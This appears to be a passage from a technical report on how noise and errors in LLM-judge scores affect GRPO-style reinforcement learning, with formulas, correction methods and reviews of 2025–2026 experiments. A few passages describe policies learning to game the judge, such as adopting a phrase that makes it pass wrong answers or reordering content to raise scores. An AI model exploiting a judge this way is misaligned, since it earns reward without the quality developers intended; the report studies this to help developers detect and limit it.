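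*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices, since a small specialized judge may be more reliable than an expensive general one on some subjects. Both papers' methods are designed to make scores accurate, but GRPO depends on the differences between scores within a group. Extra calls for a response with an uncertain score are wasted if it is clearly the worst of the eight, while two responses with close scores near the top may be worth more calls even if the judge is fairly consistent on each.

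## What score noise does to the policy update

Averaging several judge calls still leaves some noise in the scores. The harm depends on how the algorithm turns scores into an update. With the plain policy gradient, the noise averages out over many responses, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify the noise. A judge that sometimes passes wrong answers or fails right ones weakens the reward in a predictable way, which a developer can partly correct.

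### Noise in the plain policy gradient

Suppose the judge returns $R + e$ instead of the true reward $R$, and the noise $e$ averages zero for every response. The expected gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(R+e)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[e \mid x,y]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

The inner average, $\mathbb{E}[e \mid x,y]$, is zero for every response, so the last term disappears and the expected update is the same as with a perfect judge. This holds even if the noise is larger for some responses than for others.

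Noise makes individual updates less reliable. A toy policy might choose with equal probability between two answers, one worth 7 and the other 6, with a baseline of 6.5. The policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the better answer. Without noise, drawing the better answer gives an advantage of +0.5 and a log-probability gradient of +0.5. For the worse answer, both are −0.5. The product is +0.25 in either case, which moves the policy toward the better answer.

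Judge noise of 1 point adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each product. If the noise is normally distributed, a single response pushes the policy the wrong way 31% of the time. Averaging over 8 responses lowers this to 8%, and averaging over 64 lowers it to about one in 30,000 updates.

This kind of noise therefore increases the amount of data needed more than it reduces accuracy. In the previous section's simple variance model, noisy scores require $(\tau^2+\sigma_e^2)/\tau^2$ times as many responses as perfect scores for an equally reliable update, where $\tau$ is the true spread and $\sigma_e$ is the noise. This ratio equals 1/ICC, so an ICC of 0.20 means five times as many responses.

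In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed a large source of noise from a real training task. Their policies recommended films, books or music in reply to Reddit requests that several people had answered. The usual method scores eight lists of recommendations against one randomly chosen person's answer. For the film requests, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages.

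Scoring the lists against everyone's answers together matched the usual method's 2,000-step result in 25% to 53% of the steps. When both methods trained on film requests until they stopped improving, the new method's lead in recall was only 0.14 percentage points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for a 9-billion one, but 0.83 for a 4-billion one. This roughly fits the theory that noise slows training without changing the result it converges to. But the new reward also changed the target slightly and reduced ties among all eight lists from 55% of comparisons to 12%, so lower variance may not explain the whole gain.

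### Errors that the whole group shares

Subtracting the group mean removes any error that raises every score in the group equally, but it removes little of the independent noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a group of $G$ responses, the variance of this noise falls only from $\sigma_e^2$ to $\sigma_e^2(1-1/G)$, a reduction of one eighth for a group of eight.

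Real noise can be partly shared. If the errors of any two responses in the group have a correlation of $\rho$, the remaining variance is

$$\text{Var}(e_i - \bar e) = \sigma_e^2\,(1-\rho)\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

A correlation of 0.5 between the judge's errors halves the noise that reaches the advantages. The benefit disappears if only some of the responses share the error. When four of eight responses use the same argument and the judge misreads it, all four get the wrong score relative to the other four.

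### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

With independent noise, the observed scores in a group have a variance of $\tau^2+\sigma_e^2$, and their covariance with the true scores is $\tau^2$. The correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma_e^2}} = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma_e^2}} = \sqrt{\text{ICC}}$$

GRPO's advantages have the same correlation, $r$, with the true advantages, because subtracting one number from every score and dividing by another doesn't affect a correlation. In a small group the correlation varies by chance, so the formula is approximate. On average, a response receives $r$ times its true advantage. Noise makes up the rest of the variation, because the division always gives the advantages a standard deviation of 1.

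If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and judge noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is 0.5/√1.25, or 0.45. Its square is 0.20, so differences in quality account for a fifth of the variance of the advantages and noise accounts for the rest. Averaging four calls halves the standard deviation of the noise and raises the correlation to 0.71.

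Zheng and colleagues calculate how often a response gets an advantage with the correct sign. For a response whose true score lies one standard deviation from the group mean,

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau/\sigma_e}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For groups of eight and 1 point of noise per call, the two formulas give:

| True spread | Calls per response | Correlation with the true advantages | Correct sign |
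|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.71 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.89 | 98% |

To use the table, a developer needs estimates of the noise and the true spread, and the repeat-scoring test provides both. Zheng and colleagues measured how much their judges' scores varied but did not report the true spread for their training groups, so they don't show how often their advantages had the wrong sign.

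They also call the formula a best case because most responses lie closer to the mean than one standard deviation. With a spread of 0.5 and one call, a response a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean gets the correct sign only 55% of the time. They also give the reason that errors are correlated across responses to the same prompt, but this is less convincing because the error shared by all the responses cancels.

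If all eight responses are equally good, the group should add nothing to the update. But a noisy judge gives them different scores, and GRPO rescales the differences so that the advantages have a standard deviation of 1. The group then pushes the policy as strongly as a group with real differences in quality would, but in a random direction.

Averaging more calls doesn't weaken this push, because GRPO rescales small score differences to the same size as large ones. With integer scores, averaging can even make such pushes more common. Suppose the judge gives each of eight equally good responses a 7 with 95% probability and an 8 otherwise. With one call per response, all eight scores are 7 in 66% of groups, and those groups add no noise to the update. With four calls per response, all 32 scores are 7 in only 19% of groups, and the other 81% produce full-sized advantages from noise.

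These pushes still cancel over many groups, because each response is as likely to benefit as any other. Until they cancel, they add variance to the update, and their share of the update grows if the policy's responses become more alike during training.

### Leaving out the division

Dr. GRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids the stretching. As El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, describe it, the method keeps the subtraction of the group mean but drops the division by the standard deviation, as well as a division by response length. A small difference in scores then produces a small advantage. With 1 point of noise per call, the typical size of an advantage (its standard deviation) is:

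| Method | True spread 2 | True spread 0.5 | True spread 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, any number of calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dr. GRPO, one call | 2.24 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Dr. GRPO, four calls | 2.06 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

With one judge call, a group of equally good responses has less than half the influence of a group with a true spread of 2. With four calls, it has about a quarter as much, so averaging now reduces the harm from such groups. But prompts with widely varying scores dominate the update, and if the scores vary because the judge is especially inconsistent on those prompts, noise dominates the update too.

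Dividing by the standard deviation matters most for scores with many possible values. Li and colleagues point out that for pass/fail rewards in a group of eight, the standard deviation is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5. Dividing by it changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Averaged scores have no such limit. If the judge scores each of eight responses eight times and gives 63 scores of 7 and one 8, the response with the 8 averages 7.125. GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

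In one of their experiments, training on averaged rewards with this division broke down after about 850 steps, when the policy had drifted far from its starting point. Another model trained normally on averaged rewards once the researchers added controls on response length, so they describe the stretching as a worst case, not a typical result.

Training results so far don't favor dropping the division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues trained policies on the noisy single-person reward in ten settings, dividing by either the group's standard deviation or the whole batch's. Dividing by the group's gave the better test result in six settings and dividing by the batch's in four, mostly by less than half a point. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics with two imperfect reward models. The model scored 76.5% and 72.4% with GRPO, which divides by the group's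 standard deviation, and 72.6% and 70.9% with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't. All of these rewards were pass/fail, though, so neither study tests the case where the division should do the most damage.

### Using ranks instead of scores

Another option is to ignore the size of the differences altogether. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, give the best response in a group an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and space the rest evenly between them. With $\rho_i$ as the rank of response $i$, from 1 for the best to $G$ for the worst, the formula is

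$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

For eight responses, the advantages are ±2, ±1.43, ±0.86 and ±0.29.

Ranking limits the damage from one extreme score. In the earlier group where a failed call left a score of 1, the difference between the advantages of the responses scored 8 and 6 fell from 4 to 0.98 under GRPO. With ranks, it would be 3.43 if tied responses share their average rank. But when responses are equally good, ranking still gives one of them an advantage of +2 and another −2.

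How the code handles ties matters for integer scores, because the formula gives every response a different rank. If the code breaks ties by position, the six responses with a 7 in the original example get advantages from +1.43 down to −1.43 even though their scores are equal. If they share their average rank, they all get 0, and the 8 and the 6 get +2 and −2, as in GRPO.

Choi and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 using groups of eight and learned reward models, whose continuous scores seldom tie. They used GPT-5 to compare the rank-trained policies with GRPO policies from the same training step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rank-trained policy won 52% to 61% of the summary comparisons and 46% to 59% of the chat comparisons, depending on the step and the sampling temperature. The ranked method also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

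Some of this speed may come from larger updates. In a group of eight, the squared advantages are 71% larger on average with ranks than with GRPO, and Choi and colleagues used the same learning rate for both. A GRPO run with a higher learning rate would show how much of the gain comes from the ranking itself.

### When the error depends on the response

The results so far assume that the noise averages zero for every response or is the same for the whole group. The ends of the scale can break both assumptions. Suppose that without an upper limit, the judge would give one response a 7 or a 12 with equal probability, averaging 9.5, and would always give another a 9. On a scale that stops at 10, the 12 becomes a 10, so the first response averages only 8.5. Training then favors the second response, and averaging more calls makes this mistake more consistent.

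A shared error also stops canceling when some scores hit the maximum of 10. If four responses deserve 7, 8, 9 and 10 and the judge adds 2 points to each, the recorded scores are 9, 10, 10 and 10. The three best responses tie, with an advantage of +0.58 each.

The way a response presents its content can also change its score. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They rewrote each plan 55 times without changing the itinerary, for example by discussing the travelers in a different order. Three judges then scored the plans from 1 to 10 at temperature zero. For medium- and high-quality plans for eight travelers, the scores had an average variance of 1.10 across the rewrites, compared with 0.42 when the judges rescored identical text.

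Gemini-3-Flash always gave identical text the same score, so a repeat-scoring test would have found no noise. But its scores for rewrites of the same eight-person plan had a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.3 points. In one case, reordering the travelers raised a plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. Under the definitions used here, this variation is bias, not noise. Since the policy decides how to present its plans, training can reinforce whatever presentation earns a higher score.

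The researchers trace part of the variation to how the judge balances the travelers' competing needs. To reduce it, they score each traveler's satisfaction separately and combine the scores with fixed weights. A program calculates the weights from the request before it receives any plan, and gives more weight to travelers whose requirements are harder to meet. The method therefore works only if each traveler's requirements are known in advance, and the developer has to decide how to turn them into weights.

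They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters using GRPO and tested it on 650 new requests. The average benefit to the group was 6.17 before reinforcement learning, 6.50 after training with a single overall score, and 7.07 after training with the new reward. The new reward also checked facts with software tools, so more stable weights may not explain the whole gain. Lower variance didn't guarantee a better policy. For eight travelers, a rubric with fixed weights roughly halved Gemini's variance across rewrites compared with an overall score, but the policy trained with the rubric reached only 6.31.

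### Misgraded pass/fail rewards

On a pass/fail scale, an error can't be the same for right and wrong answers. The judge can only underrate a right answer and overrate a wrong one. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it fails. If the true reward $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average observed reward is

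$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R] = a + (1-a-b)\,R$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $a$. The factor $1-a-b$ remains and determines how strongly the reward separates right from wrong.

| False positives | False negatives | Average reward, wrong answer | Average reward, right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
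| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The expected update favors right answers when $a + b$ is below 1 and wrong answers when it is above 1. At exactly 1, the reward carries no information about correctness. The difference in expected reward between right and wrong answers is $1 - a - b$, and even a positive difference can be too small to be useful. As the difference shrinks, the random variation in a pass/fail reward stays about the same, so a difference of 0.7 requires roughly twice as many responses as a perfect judge would, and a difference of 0.1 requires about a hundred times as many.

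In Dr. GRPO, the expected gradient shrinks by exactly $1-a-b$. In GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues show that it shrinks by

$$(1-a-b)\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and the observed rewards. This is again the correlation between the two. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the factor is 0.70 for a prompt that the policy answers correctly half the time, 0.56 if it succeeds 10% of the time and 0.47 if it succeeds 90% of the time. GRPO therefore loses the most signal on very hard and very easy prompts.

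On the hardest prompts, all eight answers may be wrong. If the judge marks one of them correct, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, though the group should have had no effect on the policy update. With a false-positive rate of 2%, 15% of such groups contain at least one false positive, and with a rate of 10%, 57% do.

El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that misgrading lowers the accuracy at which GRPO settles. Misgrading weakens the reward but not the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model, so the penalty has more influence on the policy. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and the penalty weight is 1, their formulas give a final accuracy of 68% for a perfect judge and about 50% for a judge with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$. With a weight of 0.1, both accuracies exceed 99.9%. When the penalty is weak, slower learning matters more in practice.

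All of this assumes the judge is equally likely to pass any wrong answer to a given prompt. El Mansouri and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which judges accepted wrong solutions because they contained a phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step." If such a phrase raises the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.6, wrong answers that include it receive 0.5 more reward on average, and the policy learns to use it.

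### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows $a$ and $b$, the program can replace each observed reward with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - a}{1-a-b}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. El Mansouri and colleagues adapted this formula from Natarajan and colleagues' 2013 work on mislabeled training data.

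In Dr. GRPO, the correction restores the expected gradient. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction multiplied every advantage by the same number, $1/(1-a-b)$. The results were:

| Policy | Reward model | $a$ | $b$ | Multiplier | Accuracy without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 2.2 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
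| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 1.7 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 2.2 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 1.7 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, code | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 4.2 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, code | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 4.2 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

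The largest gains were 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. But a constant multiplier gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty without making any individual verdict more accurate. A developer could increase that weight without knowing the error rates. The main comparisons don't include an uncorrected run with a weaker penalty or a higher learning rate, so they can't show that matching the multiplier to the error rates matters.

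Similarly, Llama-3.2-1B sometimes did better when trained on rewards with artificial grading errors and a correction for them than on perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization, but the larger advantages may also have helped this model.

The formula alone has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. To get it, they subtract the variance due to misgrading from the variance of the corrected rewards. With only eight rewards, this difference can be negative, so the program sets a minimum value for it.

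With this adjustment, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other. The researchers also ran GRPO with the formula alone, which should have produced the same advantages as no correction. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with the first reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the second. They take the drop as evidence that the adjustment is necessary, but by their own algebra it should mostly reflect chance differences between runs. The drop of 3.7 points is also larger than either gain from the full method.

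The correction also requires answers whose correctness the developer already knows. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the mathematics training set, or about 1,494 examples, and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. By their bound, the estimate of $1-a-b$ from a sample of this size is within about 0.11 of the true value with 95% confidence. However, a judge may miss changed numbers less often than it misses the policy's own mistakes, so checking a sample of the policy's answers by hand would be better.

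Error rates can also change during training, so the developer has to measure them again. If the policy adopts the phrase from the earlier example in all its answers, the false-positive rate rises from 0.1 to 0.6. With $b$ at 0.2, the difference in pass rates between right and wrong answers falls from 0.7 to 0.2, but the program still corrects for 0.7. Even with current rates, the program can't identify which passes were false.

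### Correcting integer scores

For scores with more than two values, a table of probabilities replaces the two error rates. Each row shows how often the judge gives each score to responses that deserve a particular one. Wang, Liu and Li introduced this approach to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020). As an example, suppose all responses deserve a 6, 7 or 8:

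| Deserved score | Judge gives 6 | Judge gives 7 | Judge gives 8 | Average score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.6 |

On average, the judge underrates the best responses and overrates the worst. Write $C$ for the table of probabilities and $r$ for the list of deserved scores. The corrected rewards $\hat r$ have to average out to the deserved score in every row, so

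$$C\,\hat r = r, \qquad \hat r = C^{-1} r$$

The solution replaces an observed 6 with 5.8, a 7 with 6.8 and an 8 with 8.8. A response that deserves an 8 now averages 0.4 × 6.8 + 0.6 × 8.8 = 8. GRPO's rescaling cancels this kind of correction for pass/fail rewards, but not here, because the step from 7 to 8 is now twice the step from 6 to 7. If the judge scores a response several times, the program should correct each score before averaging.

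A scale from 1 to 10 requires a 10 × 10 table. Each row adds up to 1, so the developer has to estimate 90 probabilities from responses whose deserved scores are known, and human graders may not agree on those scores. The correction fails if the judge can't distinguish two levels of quality. If responses that deserve a 7 receive the same mix of scores as those that deserve an 8, two rows are identical and the table has no inverse. If the rows are similar but not identical, the corrected rewards can become very large, which magnifies both the noise and any mistakes in the table.

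The table must also apply equally to all responses that deserve the same score. If the judge gives long responses that deserve a 7 higher scores than short ones that deserve a 7, the correction doesn't remove that bias. El Mansouri and colleagues tested only pass/fail rewards and list scales with more than two values as future work.

### Giving unreliable groups less weight

Instead of correcting the rewards, a program can reduce the influence of groups in which errors do the most harm. Shen and colleagues, who showed how one wrong reward distorts a whole group, propose a method for this called S-GRPO. It assumes that every pass/fail reward has the same probability $p$ of being wrong in either direction. From the observed pass rate $\bar r$, the program estimates the true pass rate as $u = (\bar r - p)/(1-2p)$ and limits it to the range from 0 to 1. It then multiplies all the group's advantages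 by

$$w = (1-2p)\sqrt{\frac{u(1-u)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}}$$

This weight is the estimated correlation between the observed and the true rewards. Multiplying by it gives the smallest expected squared error between the observed and the true advantages. For a group of eight, the weights are:

| Responses that pass | Weight if $p$ = 0.10 | Weight if $p$ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
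| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 |

At an assumed error rate of 15%, the program ignores any group with only one pass out of eight, since that is no more than errors alone would produce. This protects the policy from false positives on prompts it always gets wrong, but it also keeps the policy from learning from a rare correct answer to a hard prompt.

Shen and colleagues trained three models on 8,500 mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over four test sets:

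| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 8.3% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base | 51.5% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

The researchers ran GRPO and S-GRPO themselves under the same settings. They ran Dr. GRPO this way only with the smallest model and took its other two figures from earlier work. Each of their own results is the average of a run's three best checkpoints, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs.

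The rewards in this experiment came from checking final answers, not from an LLM judge. Shen and colleagues had in mind errors such as correct answers reached through faulty reasoning and wrong answers despite mostly sound reasoning, but they didn't measure how often these occurred. They set $p$ by hand, and the best value was 0.10 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.15 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

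A developer with an LLM judge could estimate $p$ from human-graded responses, but a single $p$ fits only if the judge passes wrong answers at about the same rate as it fails right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model El Mansouri and colleagues used, passed 2% of wrong answers and failed 39% of right ones. With $p$ set to about 0.2 for both errors, S-GRPO would ignore every group in which only one response passed, even though that response is very likely to be correct unless right answers are extremely rare.

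## When noisy scores mislead training

According to the formulas for pass/fail rewards, random grading errors slow training when the judge's two error rates add up to less than 1 and reverse it when they add up to more than 1. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies the same boundary for GRPO-style training. It measures a judge by its distance from random guessing, which is $1-a-b$ in the notation used here.

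Researchers have also corrupted rewards on purpose. Some of their policies lost almost nothing under heavy random flipping, while others lost ten points or more. Noise can also mislead a developer who picks the highest-scoring of several candidates. Some of a judge's errors aren't random, so a policy can learn to cause them.

### Experiments that found tolerance

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for some of them at random. Each reversal applied to all four sampled answers to a problem, so right answers got 0 and wrong ones got 1.

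| Reward | Peak accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 5% |
| Correct rewards | 75.85% |
| Rewards reversed for 40% of questions | 72.02% |
| Rewards reversed for 50% of questions | Training collapsed |
| Certain phrases rewarded, answers not checked | 70.21% |

These results fit the theory in direction but not in speed. With 40% of rewards reversed, $1-a-b$ is 0.2, so the average update still favors right answers. At 50%, it favors neither right nor wrong answers. Training with a value of 0.2 should require roughly 25 times as many responses as training with a perfect reward, yet accuracy leveled off within 150 steps.

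The last row of the table suggests why. In that run, the program rewarded 40 phrases that often appear in good solutions, such as "First I need to", and did not check the answer. Accuracy still rose by 65 points. It later declined because the policy's reasoning became so long that it left no room for an answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to solve these problems before this training, which mostly brought out useful habits.

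If so, only about 5.6 of the 71 points gained with correct rewards depended on checking answers. Reversing 40% of the rewards lowered the score by 3.8 points, about two thirds of those 5.6 points. These are peak scores and the split is rough, but the same run could be described as 95% as good as one with a clean reward or as having lost most of the useful signal.

Tolerance to noise also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-3B tolerated it about as well as the 7B version, whereas Llama-3.1-8B tolerated it poorly and did worse even with correct rewards.

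Lv and colleagues ran a second experiment on open-ended requests, which are closer to the work of an LLM judge. They trained policies with three reward models that picked the more helpful of two responses 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. On 200 requests, the policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net eight requests (4%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The policy trained with the 65% model was clearly worse. A moderately inaccurate reward model may therefore be good enough, but a test of this size would miss a modest drop in policy quality.

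### Experiments that found harm

Lv and colleagues reversed rewards for whole questions because they expected errors in individual responses to matter even less, slowing training with little effect on the final result. El Mansouri and colleagues tested errors in individual responses, and most of their policies lost a lot. Before they tried their correction on real reward models, they trained policies with Dr. GRPO on correct rewards and on rewards with artificial errors:

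| Policy and test | No errors | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

The largest Qwen model lost more than half its accuracy, while the larger Llama model lost almost nothing. Lv and colleagues saw the reverse in these two families, so the rule that strong models tolerate noise is too simple.

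Part of the loss may come from the penalty El Mansouri and colleagues use to keep the policy near its starting point, because the penalty has more influence when errors weaken the reward. Lv and colleagues used no such penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that, under their model of the errors, a policy trained on noisy rewards still ends up better than the reference model.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied a different kind of error, in which the answer key is wrong. They began with a surprising 2025 result from Shao and colleagues, who had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers that were supposedly all incorrect. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 came within five points of what it reached when trained on correct answers.

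Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these "incorrect" answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had rejected a correct answer because of its format. They rechecked the whole dataset with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge, and read samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong.

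Compared with training on correct answers, training on these lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC (the last two are sets of competition problems). The policy did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. With random whole numbers as the answer key, the policy ended up worse than before training.

The damage grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. At 50%, Zhu and Kang tried five algorithms meant to stabilize training or correct for errors, including Dr. GRPO and a correction that they supplied with the true error rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct answers.

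Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people, using BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples by hand and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected versions. Training on the original version gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. The test set had about 500 questions, so a single gap of 5.7 points would be only moderately convincing, but all five models showed a gap in the same direction.

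### Why the results disagree

The effect of scoring errors on training depends most on whether the error changes when the policy tries again. If each response gets a new random error, the errors partly cancel, and no answer is wrongly rewarded for long. A wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time the policy makes it.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written the wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's mathematics data, so the policy was also likely to give them. The average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the right ones because the policy only had to repeat its own mistakes. A developer who watched only the reward curve would therefore have preferred the bad run. The wording of the policy trained on wrong answers became less varied, and its responses were 5% to 24% shorter than those of the policy trained on correct answers.

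Zhu and Kang argue that the random flips used by Lv and colleagues are unrealistic because the programs that check mathematics answers are deterministic. An LLM judge can make both random and consistent errors, though only the random ones count as noise in this report. A judge that gives the same response a 6 and then an 8 is making an error that resembles random flips. Overlooking a false claim on every call is a consistent error, and it has the same effect as a wrong answer key.

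How much a noisy reward seems to help also depends on the baseline. Lv and colleagues measured progress from a starting accuracy of 5%, so even a reward that ignores the answers appears to produce a large gain. Zhu and Kang compared their policies with one trained on format alone. Against that baseline, the two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both found that correct rewards were unnecessary for most of the early gain but necessary for the rest.

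None of these experiments added controlled noise to a judge's 1 to 10 scores. The mathematics and database experiments used pass/fail rewards. The open-ended experiment varied the accuracy of a learned reward model, which changes the model's bias as well as its noise.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Random errors that average out in the policy update can still mislead a developer who uses scores to pick the best candidate. Suppose eight responses are equally good and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. Noise alone will put the highest score about 1.42 points above the average.

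If the responses do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Write $m_n$ for the average height of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.42 for $n=8$. With normally distributed quality and noise,

$$\text{apparent gain} = m_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{real gain} = \text{ICC} \times \text{apparent gain}$$

For eight responses and 1 point of noise, the gains over an average response are:

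| True spread | Apparent gain | Real gain | Gain with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 2.55 | 2.85 |

When the candidates' true quality varies as much as the judge's noise, half of the apparent gain from picking the highest-scoring candidate is real. The false part of the gain grows with the number of candidates. If all candidates are equally good, the highest-scoring of 16 still appears 1.77 points better than average, and the highest-scoring of 64 appears 2.34 points better.

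**Best-of-n data.** Some developers sample several responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score and train the policy to imitate it. If the responses average 6 and the winners average 8, the winners may deserve only a 7 on average. The developer can detect this by scoring each winner again in a fresh call, because the new score doesn't include the error that helped the response get selected. If the choice depends only on noise, the data is no worse than a random sample, but the developer has generated several responses per prompt for no gain in quality.

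A judge whose scores correlate well with quality across a whole dataset can still be poor at picking the best response to a single prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) cites a result from Landesberg (2026), who tested a judge with an overall correlation of 0.47. Choosing the response it rated highest captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. Ties and weak rankings among responses to the same prompt explained the gap, and pairwise comparison raised the figure to 61%.

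**Checkpoints.** A developer who saves 20 checkpoints during training usually keeps the one with the best test result. If all 20 are equally good and each average score has an independent standard error of 0.1 points, the best will seem about 0.19 points better than the rest. Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts removes the part of the error they share. Lv and colleagues report peak accuracies, and Shen and colleagues use their best three checkpoints, so both sets of scores are probably somewhat too high.

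**Prompt search.** Suppose a developer tests 30 wordings of the judge's prompt on 100 responses graded by people, and each wording has a true agreement rate of 80% with those grades. The standard error of each measured rate is 4 percentage points, so the best wording could score 88% by chance. A wording that really was better could get the same result, and the search alone can't distinguish the two cases. A search can also select a broken prompt, as when the constant default score of 3 made one look like the best.

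The remedy is to select with one set of scores and report another. For a single response, scoring it again with a new judge call is enough. A checkpoint or judge prompt also needs to be tested on new items, because it may happen to suit the ones used to select it.

### A judge in a revision loop

In July 2026, Kim published a detailed test of a judge that guides repeated revisions. The task was for a model to convert a picture of a table into HTML. This task has a correct answer, so Kim could check each of the judge's choices against TEDS, an exact measure of similarity to that answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither the judge nor the model saw the correct answer.

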